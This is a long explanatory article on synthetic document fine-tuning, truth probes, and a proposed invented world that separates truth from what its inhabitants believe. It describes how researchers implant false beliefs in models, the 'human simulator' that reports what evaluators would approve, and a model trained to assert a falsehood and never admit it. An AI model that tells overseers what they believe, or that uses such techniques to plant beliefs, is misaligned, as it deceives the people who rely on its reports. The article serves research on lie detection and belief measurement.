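# Training language models on invented worlds to separate truth from what people believe

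## Why truth and human opinion are hard to tell apart in a language model

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is a way of changing what a language model treats as true. Researchers describe an invented fact or world, have a language model write thousands of documents that take it for granted, and train the target model on those documents. Afterwards, the target model often answers questions as if the invention were real. Researchers can also invent a world where people believe one thing but records and measurements show another, and test which one the model adopts. They can then check whether the model's internal signal that seems to mark statements as true follows the evidence or people's opinions.

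That check is very hard to run in the real world, because almost every statement a researcher can confidently label as true is also one that informed people accept.

### Next-word training, activations and truth probes

A language model is a large network with adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of human text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An automatic procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. The objective contains no term for truth. Representing the fact that Paris is in France helps the model predict text about Paris, but where writers keep repeating an error, the model has to give that error a high probability to predict their text well.

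Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen body of text. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. SDF is a kind of fine-tuning that still trains the model to predict the next word, as in pretraining.

While a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list is a point in a space with that many dimensions, so researchers can test whether true and false statements land in different regions. They do this by fitting a truth probe, a simple and usually linear classifier, to the activations, without changing the model's weights.

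Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built probes from plain statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They read the activation at the punctuation mark that closes the sentence, because experiments in which they swapped activations between prompts had shown that this position affects whether the model goes on to output "TRUE" or "FALSE". Their mass-mean probe needs almost no machinery. Take the mean activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and subtract the mean activation of the false ones, μ⁻:

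θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The result θ is a direction in activation space. To score a new statement with activation x (after centring the data on its mean), compute

p(x) = σ(θ · x),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A high score puts the statement on the "true" side.

This works surprisingly well on larger models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("sixty-one is larger than fifty-four") classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. When Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the activations of false statements, the model became much more likely to label them true. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the best mass-mean direction closed 85% of the gap between false and true statements.

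Marks and Tegmark also ruled out the possibility that the probe merely detects likely text. In negated sentences, the likely text can be false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates "France" as the most probable country. Across the negated translation statements, truth and the probability of the text correlated at −0.89, and a probe that had learned only likelihood did worse than chance on this kind of data. But Marks and Tegmark say their statements are too simple and uncontroversial to separate truth from "commonly believed".

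### What the labels leave open

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had already stated this objection in general form. A probe learns to predict the label, and many properties match the label on any dataset that people can label reliably. Besides truth, the candidates include "true and commonly believed", "accepted by the scientific community" and "believed by person X". They compare this to an image classifier trained on cows only on grass and camels only on sand, which may then mistake a cow on a beach for a camel. If the labellers also share an error, a probe for common belief will fit the data better than a probe for truth.

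A small calculation shows how the mass-mean probe gets caught. Suppose a model represents truth along a vector t and wide acceptance along another vector c. A true and accepted statement then sits at t + c, and a false and rejected one at −t − c. If the training set contains only these, as a list of city locations does, the mass-mean direction is θ = 2(t + c), an even blend of both features. Now take a statement that is true but that people reject, at t − c. Its score before squeezing is

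2(t + c) · (t − c) = 2(|t|² − |c|²).

When truth and opinion disagree, the probe's output depends on which of the two vectors is longer. Its accuracy on city locations would be perfect either way, so that accuracy doesn't show which one is longer. If people rejected half the true statements in the training set and accepted half the false ones, c would cancel out and θ would be 2t, but rejected truths and accepted falsehoods are hard to obtain.

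Methods that don't use labels have the same problem. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive probabilities that sum to one. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and "false or not commonly believed" also sum to one, so this condition cannot single out truth. When they tried the method on simple sentences and their negations, accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and the probes had mostly learned to detect the word "not".

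There is some reason to think that a language model represents opinion separately from fact. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues with short stories whose main character may hold a mistaken belief. Linear probes could accurately recover both what the character believed and what was really the case. A probe meant to find truth could therefore find a signal for what a person believes instead. The result is also mildly encouraging, because it suggests that someone with the right examples can separate the two signals, at least in short stories.

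### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. People choose among plans by looking at these forecasts. A plan that tampers with the camera can therefore look excellent, even though the predictor must account for the tampering to forecast the picture correctly.

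The natural remedy is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Its trainers use scenes simple enough that people are certain of the answer, and hope it will still answer honestly in scenes that people cannot follow. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer.

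On the training scenes both give the same answers, so training cannot favour one over the other on accuracy. If the people who supply the answers make mistakes, the human simulator scores better in training because it reproduces them. The two give different answers only when the camera is fooled. Alignment Research Center's follow-up to its report, *ELK prize results*, describes two cases with identical footage. The diamond is safe in one and gone in the other, and the human simulator answers "yes" both times.

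Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* applies the argument to a language model trained on a list of correct answers. Even if the list has no errors, training on it does not favor telling the truth over telling questioners what they believe is true.

A linear truth probe is too simple to simulate human reasoning, so it can report what people would say instead of what is true only if the model has already computed what people would say. Pretraining strongly favors computing this, because the training text consists of what people say.

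### Why popular misconceptions do not settle it

One approach is to test models on questions that many people get wrong. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 such questions in 38 categories, from health to conspiracy theories. They are designed to elicit "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that next-word training encourages because they are common in the training text. The results are now dated, but they showed that the effect was real. The best model of the time, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you get seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but uninformative answer.

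TruthfulQA can therefore show whether a model repeats folklore, but not whether a model that avoids folklore is tracking truth or informed opinion. Lin and colleagues judged answers by a standard similar to that of scientific articles or Wikipedia, and each question comes with a source that supports its answers. Informed people have already rejected these misconceptions in the text that models learn from. The 94% human baseline came from one person with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question, and Lin and colleagues suspect that haste explains some of the remaining 6%. A perfect simulator of this person would also have scored 94%, with no sensitivity to truth beyond what the person could look up.

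Using past mistakes to separate truth from opinion has the same problem. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) sorts statements by whether they are true today and whether a historical figure would have endorsed them. For example, "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" is false, but Darwin's contemporaries believed it. This separates truth from the opinion of the 1880s, as a study of role-play needs, but not from current opinion, because people today also think the statement is false and the correction appears throughout the pretraining text.

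The test requires a list of true statements that today's experts reject. Nobody can write this list, because any claim that someone could confidently include is one that informed people already accept.

### What an invented world adds

The designer of an invented world decides what is true and, separately, what the inhabitants believe. For example, the designer might stipulate that a lake loses its water through a crack in its bed, write gauge readings that fit the crack and rule out evaporation, and have every villager and schoolbook attribute the loss to the sun. The designer can write as many claims as the experiment needs for each of the four combinations of true or false and accepted or rejected, and the labels don't depend on anyone having discovered the truth.

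A second advantage is that no pretraining text settles why this lake is shrinking, so the model can't rely on a remembered answer. It must draw its conclusion from the new documents and its general knowledge about lakes. That general knowledge is a complication, because it biases the model against in-world truths that conflict with ordinary physics.

The design separates truth from what the inhabitants believe, but not from what a careful outsider would conclude, because an outsider who read the gauge readings would agree with the designer. If a model's internal signal follows the evidence about the lake, this test can't show whether the signal represents the truth or what a clever reader would conclude. Such a result would rule out the crudest human simulator, which repeats what the people around it say, but not a more sophisticated one.

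The experiment also assumes that a probe means the same thing before and after fine-tuning. The evidence for this is fairly good, with exceptions. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction on the original Qwen3-32B model and applied it unchanged to 15 adapted models. In all of them, it still separated ordinary true statements from false ones, with an AUC between 0.94 and 1.00. (AUC is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one.) But Sturgeon and colleagues found that training which made a model broadly misaligned also turned its truth direction considerably, to a cosine of about 0.58 with the old one, where 1 would mean no change, so they fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model.

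### What these studies mean by "belief"

Researchers in this field say that a model believes a claim when it consistently behaves as if the claim were true, not merely when it repeats the claim on request. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) sets a stricter standard called belief depth. The model should also use the claim in tasks that involve it only indirectly, stand by it when challenged, and represent it internally the way it represents genuine knowledge. For example, a model that has absorbed the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven, even if the prompt doesn't mention baking temperatures.

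*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) instead defines a model's "default belief" as whatever its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, and checks this by sampling five answers to each question. It then discards every question on which the assistant's answer disagrees with the facts. This is sensible for lie detection, but belief, truth and informed opinion all coincide again in the remaining data.

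Researchers adopt all of these working definitions because they are measurable, and none requires a model to have human experiences or convictions. Sturgeon and colleagues call their own use of "belief" "an operational shorthand" and grant that a probe may be tracking something close to belief, such as how coherent a statement is or how likely it is to appear.

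## Designing an invented world whose inhabitants are wrong

Building an invented world of this kind and testing a model on it takes five steps.

1. Fix the in-world truth: what happens in this world and why, in enough detail to work out what any measurement there would show.
2. Fix the in-world consensus, deciding claim by claim whether the inhabitants accept it.
3. Write testimony documents, such as sermons, letters and schoolbooks, in which inhabitants assert what they believe.
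4. Write evidence documents, such as ledgers and inspection notes, which record observations that bear on a claim but leave the conclusion unstated.
5. Train the model on all the documents, then run a truth probe on new statements about the world.

The designer sets out both layers in a universe context, a description several paragraphs long from which a language model writes the documents.

The statements for the probe have to fill four cells: true and believed, true and disbelieved, false and believed, and false and disbelieved. All four should hold the same kind of claim. If the cells where the inhabitants are wrong hold claims about causes and the others hold trivia such as the number of wells, a probe can tell the cells apart by subject matter. The inhabitants should also be right about causes as often as they are wrong. Otherwise the model could learn that they are always mistaken and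 invert whatever they assert instead of using the evidence.

### A constructed example: the island fever

Suppose an island of 400 households suffers from a fever that everyone blames on the mist in the low ground. The real cause is contaminated water in the north well. Half the households draw from the north well and half from the south, and half of each group live in the mist. The designer fixes the number of households that fall ill in a year:

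| | In the mist | In clear air | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| North well | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| South well | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Both wells | 33 of 200 (16.5%) | 33 of 200 (16.5%) | 66 of 400 (16.5%) |

Drawing from the north well multiplies the risk of fever by ten. Living in the mist does not change that risk, either overall or among the users of either well. The islanders could still understandably blame the mist. For example, the well might flood in autumn, when the mist is thickest, so that mist and fever arrive in the same weeks.

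These percentages don't have to appear in any document. A physician's ledger can list the sick by name, the well-keeper's book can record who draws water where, and a surveyor's notes can show which houses stand in the mist. The model then has to combine facts from many documents, which it may not be able to do.

The northern households could differ in some other way, such as their diet, so the designer can add an accident that tests the effect of the well separately. The rope of the north well breaks, its users draw from the south well for two months, and their rate of new cases falls to the southern level until someone mends the rope.

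Here is one statement from each cell, with the verdict that two idealised probes would give:

| Statement | In-world truth | Islanders' opinion | Truth-tracking probe | Consensus-tracking probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worms cause the holes in the island's boats. | True | Believed | True | True |
| Water from the north well causes the fever. | True | Disbelieved | True | False |
| The mist causes the fever. | False | Believed | False | True |
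| Eating eels causes the fever. | False | Disbelieved | False | False |

The two probes give different answers only on the statements about the well and the mist. With equal numbers of statements in each cell, the consensus-tracking probe would be 50% accurate overall, which looks like guessing even though it follows opinion perfectly. Researchers therefore need to report results for each cell separately.

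Researchers also have to decide what to train the probe on. Anthropic describes two options on its Alignment Science blog. A standard truth probe learns only from ordinary facts. An adversarial probe also learns from some implanted claims and is tested on others. On the island, a standard probe would show which mixture of truth and opinion existing probes pick up. An adversarial probe, trained on some contested claims labeled by whether they are true in the invented world, would show whether the model has a separate truth signal that a better-trained probe could find.

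The labels must not contain the islanders' mistakes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an evaluator rewards agents for their answers and makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent becomes an "evaluation simulator", a generalisation of the human simulator that gives the answer the evaluator would approve. Mistaken labels also push a linear probe towards the answers the evaluator would approve, but the island's designer can keep the labels free of error. A second theorem in the paper shows that a risk remains even with correct labels if the evaluator would make mistakes anywhere outside the training data. The probe therefore needs testing on disputes excluded from its training.

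### How many contested statements the test needs

A real probe may respond to truth and opinion at once. A simple regression can measure how much each contributes:

score = a · truth + b · consensus + noise

Truth is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and consensus is +1 for a believed statement and −1 for a disbelieved one. A pure truth-tracker has b = 0, and a pure consensus-tracker has a = 0.

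Suppose half the statements are true, half are believed, and truth and consensus agree on 95% of them. Their correlation r is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. With n statements and noise of variance σ², the variance of the estimate of a is

Var(â) = σ² / [n(1 − r²)].

In a balanced design, with equal numbers of statements in all four cells, r is 0 and the variance is σ²/n. At r = 0.9, the variance is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, times as large, so 400 such statements give the same precision about a as 76 balanced ones.

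Statements on which truth and opinion agree give only the sum a + b, and contested statements give only the difference a − b, so estimating a requires both kinds. Only 20 of the 400 statements are contested, and they contribute 95% of the uncertainty in the estimate.

Contested statements alone aren't enough either. They leave the sum unknown, and they can't show whether a probe detects "true and commonly believed", as Levinstein and Herrmann worried one might. Such a probe gives a high score in one cell and the same low score in the other three, which no choice of a and b can reproduce. Fitting these scores requires a third term, d · truth · consensus, and researchers can estimate d only if they have statements in all four cells.

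The n in these formulas counts independent facts. Fifty rewordings of the claim about the north well would mostly repeat the same measurement, so the island needs dozens of separate disputes, which take a lot of training text. Slocum and colleagues typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to implant a single fact, at about 500 tokens each. At the upper figure, forty disputes would take 400,000 documents and 200 million tokens, although one document can cover several disputes. Those figures are for documents that assert the fact outright, and a fact that the model has to infer may need more.

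Repeating a smaller set of documents during training reduces the number that must be written. Slocum and colleagues found that this worked well for plausible facts. But for one egregious fact, cutting the number of unique documents from 40,000 to 2,000 with the same amount of training lowered belief, as measured by open-ended questions, from 80% to 50%.

Another way to reduce training is to cover many facts in one run. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on documents about many facts. Each document opens with a tag stating its fact, so the model learns to treat whatever the tag contains as true. The method performs nearly as well as fact-by-fact SDF on some evaluations but falls short on others. It could supply the island's background, but not its contested truths, because the model no longer has to work out a truth from evidence if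 the prompt states it.

### FictionalQA, an invented world with one layer

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) built a similar but simpler world to study how models memorise facts. They had GPT-4o invent 100 events, giving it random words and a year as inspiration and steering it away from science fiction. The model expanded each event into a sheet of people, places, times and reasons. From each sheet it wrote 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts. It then wrote five questions for each of the 1,500 documents.

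To make sure that the questions depended on the invented events, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt each one without the document. They kept only the questions it could not answer and removed duplicates, which left 3,036 of the original 7,500.

In this world, all the documents about an event come from the same sheet, and nothing in the design makes the people in them wrong about what happened. A model that learned what the documents assert would therefore give the same answers as a model that learned what happened.

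The results are still useful for building a world with two layers. Training on the bare fact sheets improved the models' answers less than training on the varied documents, even though the models had memorised most of the sheets. A model might likewise memorise the fever ledger and never use it, which is a reason to spread the evidence over diaries, letters and reports as well. Kirchenbauer and colleagues caution that there were far fewer sheets than documents, so they can't say how much of the difference is due to format. They also mixed 5% fiction into 95% ordinary web text, because at 50% or 100% fiction the models seemed to memorise the wording without any period of generalising.

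The most awkward result is that the model improved almost as much on events it had never seen as on those it was trained on. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on two-thirds of the events and tested it on all of them with four-option questions. Accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.3% on the trained events and from 30.5% to 43.4% on the untrained ones. Some of the gain may come from weak answer options. "Western and Eastern" was an option in almost a third of the questions, and the model often chose it before training but stopped choosing it afterwards. But Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the model mostly learned general patterns of the fictional text rather than individual facts.

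The fever experiment therefore needs a second island that appears in no training document. If the model becomes equally good at questions about both islands, it has learned what answers such questions usually have. The experiment also needs control statements about the real world, to check that training hasn't changed unrelated beliefs. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's beliefs about such control statements stayed largely stable, but the false facts did not always strongly affect its related beliefs.

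### Existing knowledge and the mirror world

Dirty wells cause disease in the real world, and medical writers long ago rejected the idea that bad air does. A model may therefore favour the well as the explanation before it has seen any documents about the island. To address this, the designer creates a mirror world in which the mist causes the fever and the islanders blame the well. The designer swaps the two causes in the household counts and the testimony, then trains a second copy of the original model on the result.

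Adding a term for prior knowledge to the regression shows what the mirror achieves:

score = a · truth + b · consensus + k · prior + noise

Prior is +1 for the well statement and −1 for the mist statement in both worlds. Let D be the score of the well statement minus the score of the mist statement. Then

original world: D₁ = 2a − 2b + 2k

mirror world: D₂ = −2a + 2b + 2k

Subtracting D₂ from D₁ cancels the effect of prior knowledge, leaving (D₁ − D₂)/4 = a − b. For example, a probe might be unaffected by truth (a = 0) but respond to consensus with b = 1 and to prior knowledge with k = 2. In the original world D₁ is 2, so the well scores higher than the mist and the probe seems to track truth. In the mirror world D₂ is 6, so (D₁ − D₂)/4 is −1, which correctly shows that the probe tracks consensus.

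The subtraction assumes that prior knowledge shifts the score by the same amount in both worlds. Prior knowledge may also stop the model from learning the mirror world, since Slocum and colleagues found that egregious facts benefit from more documents. Designers can reduce this problem by measuring the model's prior first and choosing disputes on which it is weak.

A suitable measure, from *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), is the margin by which a model favours the true version of a fact over the false one, before and after fine-tuning. The margin before training is the model's prior belief, and the margin afterwards is its "surviving belief in the true fact". When Qwen 3.6-27B was trained with instructions to assert a false fact and never admit that it was false, misalignment rose with this surviving belief. A model that has only half learned a mirror world could also become misaligned, though training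 on documents that describe a world is gentler than training with orders to assert a falsehood. Such misalignment would affect the measurement, because training that makes a model broadly misaligned can also rotate its truth direction.

The same problem arises in tests of scientific reasoning. If a model is given data on an orbit and answers with the inverse-square law of gravity, it may have worked this out from the data or recognised the setting. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) therefore introduces Synthetic Universes, invented physical worlds in which familiar knowledge sometimes agrees with the evidence and sometimes conflicts with it. These worlds resemble the original and mirror islands, but they have no inhabitants whose opinions could contradict the data.

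### Hints that leak into the documents

The language model that writes the documents is given the universe context, which includes the real cause of the fever. It may include a remark about how little the islanders suspect, or have a grandmother wonder about the taste of the water. The target model could then learn the truth from these hints instead of from the household records.

To keep the true cause of the fever out of the testimony, the designer can give the model that writes it only what an islander would know. A short program, not a language model, should generate the household records so that the counts are exact. The designer can then adapt the blind check from *FictionalQA* by showing a fresh model the testimony without the evidence and asking what causes the fever. If it names the well more often than a model that has read nothing about the island, the testimony gives away the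 true cause.

The plot can also leak the answer, though more subtly. A language model has processed many stories in which a whole village is wrong and a neglected ledger holds the answer, so it could guess that the islanders are wrong without weighing the evidence. The mirror world doesn't help here, because "the crowd is wrong" gives the right answer in both worlds. One remedy is to include disputes where the islanders are right. It would also help to add a control world with the same documents, except that the counts show 16 or 17 of every 100 households falling ill, whichever well they use and wherever they live. If a model still favored blaming the well in that world, its preference could not come from the evidence.

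An inhabitant may also state the truth outright. If one physician writes that the well is to blame, a probe that marks the claim as true may only reflect that physician's statement. The designer can search the documents for such statements, including paraphrases, and delete them. Alternatively, the designer can give every disbelieved claim a few supporters, so that minority support no longer indicates which claim is true. For example, as many islanders could blame the eels as blame the well.

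Style can also reveal which claims are true. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, the short version of Levinstein and Herrmann's paper, lists "true and in the style of Wikipedia" and "true or asserted in textbooks" among the properties that a probe might detect instead of truth. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) argues that models contain features they can use to group truthful speakers together. If the island's ledgers support only true claims and its sermons contain only false ones, a model can sort claims by source. Sermons should therefore include some true claims, and some official reports should repeat the consensus error.

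Finally, a belief that everyone holds will normally also be the claim the documents repeat most, so a probe that responds to repetition could seem to follow consensus. The designer can separate the two by having the documents mention some universal beliefs rarely and some fringe beliefs often.

### Checking that the model has drawn the conclusion

Even with clean documents, the model may never have connected the fever with the well. If so, it has learned what the islanders think and nothing that contradicts it. Finding that a probe follows consensus in such a model is not evidence about probes, because the model has no separate knowledge of the truth for a probe to detect.

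The researcher should therefore first ask the model to predict who will fall ill next. Suppose one new family moves into a house in clear air and draws water from the north well, while another moves into the mist and draws from the south well. The household records imply a risk of 30% for the first family and 3% for the second, but the islanders would expect the second family to be at greater risk. The researcher should ask about an outcome rather than a cause, because "What causes the fever?" may elicit the islanders' usual answer.

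If the model bases its predictions on the well and the probe still marks the mist statement as true, the probe has missed something the model can use. If the model bases its predictions on the mist, the researcher has to improve the evidence before learning anything from the probe. The prediction test, like the probe, needs the mirror world and the untrained island as controls, because a model that knows nothing about the island might also guess that the well is dangerous.

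Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that fine-tuning a model for an experiment does little to solve the problem of finding out what it believes, so a researcher can't skip this check. They recommend putting the model into closely related counterfactual scenarios and observing how its behaviour changes. For the fever, that means asking about all four combinations of well and mist, to see whether the well or the mist changes the model's prediction.

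*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* scores prediction separately from recovery of the true mechanism, because a model can predict unseen data without having found the law that produced them. On the island, a model might have learned that certain families get the fever, or that the north is unhealthy, without connecting either to the water. Asking about a change to the island helps to distinguish these patterns from knowledge of the cause. If a new pipe carries water from the north well to houses in the south, a model that has identified the water as the cause should predict that fever will appear in those houses.

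### The nearest published experiments

We found no published experiment that trains a model on a world with all four cells, though we could easily have missed a proposal in a forum post. Several studies include parts of the design.

Sturgeon and colleagues studied statements on which truth and opinion differ, but without an invented world. They trained a probe to separate statements that people of a past era believed from statements that were false for that era too. The probe's direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction, which suggests that the model represents whether the era endorsed a statement separately from whether it is true. But they note that the era's mistaken beliefs are plausible-sounding falsehoods, so the probe may have detected plausibility instead. The designer of an invented island can make the falsehoods its inhabitants reject just as plausible as the ones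 they accept. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trains models to err whenever a character called Bob appears in the prompt, which pairs true labels with systematically wrong ones.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) shows why the contested cells matter. It compares two ways of judging whether an answer is correct, using either the model's own probability that the answer is true or a probe on the model's activations. With Qwen2-7B on ordinary question sets, the two did about equally well: the model's own probability scored 0.93 to 0.95 and the probe scored 0.91 to 0.97. On TruthfulQA, the model's own probability fell to 0.48 while the probe stayed at 0.93. A comparison on ordinary questions alone would have missed this difference. However, the probe could be following informed opinion rather than truth.

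In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial data to study why a truth direction forms at all. Each training sequence contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as a country followed by its capital. The attributes are either both correct or both random, so when the first is wrong, a model can lower its confidence in the usual answer for the second. The one-layer models first memorised the correct pairs and later developed a direction that separated true sequences from false ones.

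Real text may provide a similar incentive, because falsehoods cluster. Ravfogel and colleagues found that, in a corpus of news articles, two events from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance.

But in their toy world, the correct attribute of a subject is by definition the one that appears most often with it, so truth and majority opinion always coincide and the contested cells are empty. To fill them, a designer would have to give some subjects a common but wrong attribute and include other sentences that imply the right one.

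Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the probability that a model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0%, while smaller ones showed no preference for the truth. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, no model preferred the correct solution, and the largest scored 48.8%. One differently constructed false rule was an exception, at 55.6%.

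The islanders' belief about the mist is a consistent error, since everyone makes the same mistake. The fever world is also harder than Krestnikov's in one respect, because no document on the island states the true cause, whereas half of his solutions were correct. A designer could test how much the consistency matters by building a version in which some islanders blame the mist, others the eels and others the moon. The choice should be random, because a model could learn a pattern such as all the fishermen blaming the eels and all the farmers blaming the mist. When Krestnikov made the choice of error predictable from the problem, in models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct share fell from 5 points above 50% to 7 points below it.

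## How models are trained on documents from an invented world

Training a model from scratch, as Krestnikov did, is impractical for a model large enough to reason about wells and fevers. SDF starts from a finished chat model instead. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) described the usual recipe in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, and used it to implant false facts in Claude 3.5 Haiku and several other models. Six months later, Slocum and colleagues refined it, mainly on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Both groups wanted the model to accept a single story, so all their documents support it.

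### Writing the documents

The method begins with a universe context, which describes the invented world. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, the context gives the temperature along with background, supporting reasons and consequences. This detail helps keep the documents consistent. For example, the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law leaves open whether the Earth's year would have a different length, and if the context doesn't settle this, different documents could give different answers.

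A language model then condenses the context into a list of key facts. For each fact, it lists types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks or news articles. It expands each type into specific ideas and writes one or more documents for each idea. These intermediate steps spread the documents over many settings. Without them, a model given the same request thousands of times would tend to write the same few documents repeatedly.

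A few facts can produce many documents. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a corpus with 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact, 40 ideas per type and between 1 and 10 documents per idea. That makes 33,000 ideas and, at an average of 5.5 documents each, about 180,000 documents.

Finally, the language model criticises and rewrites each document. This removes leftover placeholders such as "[Name here]" and sentences that accidentally state the real fact. Wang and colleagues first reported that revision greatly strengthened belief, but they corrected this in June 2025. A bug had kept the universe context from the model that wrote the first drafts, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it, and revision removed those contradictions. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues found that one round of revision improved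 belief and that a second round made no difference or slightly weakened it.

### Keeping the invented subject in its place

A model trained only on the invented documents tends to bring up their subject where it isn't relevant. For example, Slocum and colleagues implanted the false claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and won unanimous approval. They then counted how often the model mentioned the drug when asked questions such as what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy. Models trained on the documents alone mentioned their implanted subjects much more often than the original model did.

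This happens because the training documents all concern one subject, so a constant bias towards that subject helps the model predict them. Slocum and colleagues counter this in two ways. They mix the 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, on which the bias makes predictions worse. They also put the tag "DOCTAG", in angle brackets, before every synthetic document. The model can then learn to raise the subject after the tag, which users' questions don't contain.

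The tag is masked, which means that the model processes it but gets no training in producing it. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂, and so on, the quantity that training minimises is

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where mₜ is 0 for the tokens of the tag and 1 for all others. When Slocum and colleagues left the tag unmasked, belief fell, especially on questions about the fact's consequences. When they kept the masked tag but removed the web pages, the model mentioned the subject more often. The two measures together greatly reduced unwanted mentions without much loss of belief, although the models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original did. Not everyone uses the tag: the corpus of 33,000 ideas described above has none.

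These measures matter for experiments with probes because the bias also affects activations. Slocum and colleagues ran a small model on ordinary web text before and after training it on synthetic documents alone. The average difference between the two sets of activations contained clear traces of the implanted fact, even though the text was unrelated to it. Mixing web pages into the training data reduced the traces.

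Neither measure fixes the synthetic documents' tendency to use words that express surprise much more often than web text does. When asked whether it had any surprising beliefs, a model trained on these documents often named the implanted fact. Slocum and colleagues advise researchers to make sure that the model writing the documents doesn't describe the facts as surprising. On the island, a ledger that described its figures as surprising would mark them as implanted more clearly than the figures themselves.

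### Changing the weights

Both groups usually train with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the corrected matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA,

where B has only r columns, A has only r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. The number r is the rank. Wang and colleagues used r = 64 and α = 128. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has about 67 million entries, but a rank-64 correction to it has only about 1 million adjustable numbers.

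LoRA saves memory and computation, but training all the weights worked better when Wang and colleagues implanted egregiously false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. Slocum and colleagues tested LoRA at rank 1, which needs only 16,384 adjustable numbers for the same matrix. One pass over 40,000 documents implanted facts much less well at rank 1 than at rank 64, but ten passes at rank 1 produced strong belief. Such a small change to the weights may be easier for researchers to interpret.

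Training on the documents does little damage to the model's other abilities, at least when the model has open weights or the researchers have direct access to it. Wang and colleagues found no substantial change in Claude 3.5 Haiku or Llama 3.3 70B on tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety. GPT-4o-mini did much worse after training, probably because the documents had to be formatted as conversations. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted no other format, so the researchers used the word "DOCTAG" as the user's message and the document as the assistant's reply.

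### Cost and scale

In their main runs, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each per fact, or 20 million tokens per fact. Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they used for most experiments, and would cost about $16 with GPT-4.1 nano.

At the same price per document, generating the 400,000 documents that forty island disputes might need would cost about $800 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding the mirror world and the control world without a dangerous well would raise the total to about $2,400, plus the cost of training. The main obstacle is therefore more likely to be getting the text to have the intended effect than paying for it.

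Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents and found that belief typically emerges between 2,000 and 10,000. At 10,000, the models already answered direct questions in line with the more plausible false facts. Larger corpora still helped with egregious facts and with a harder test in which the model sees both the true and the false universe context and must choose which is more likely to be real.

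Synthetic text seems to be a reasonable substitute for real text. Wang and colleagues collected news reports about events that happened after a model's training data ended, then trained one copy of the model on the reports and another on the same number of tokens of synthetic documents about the events. The second copy learned the events about as well as the first.

### What makes a document effective

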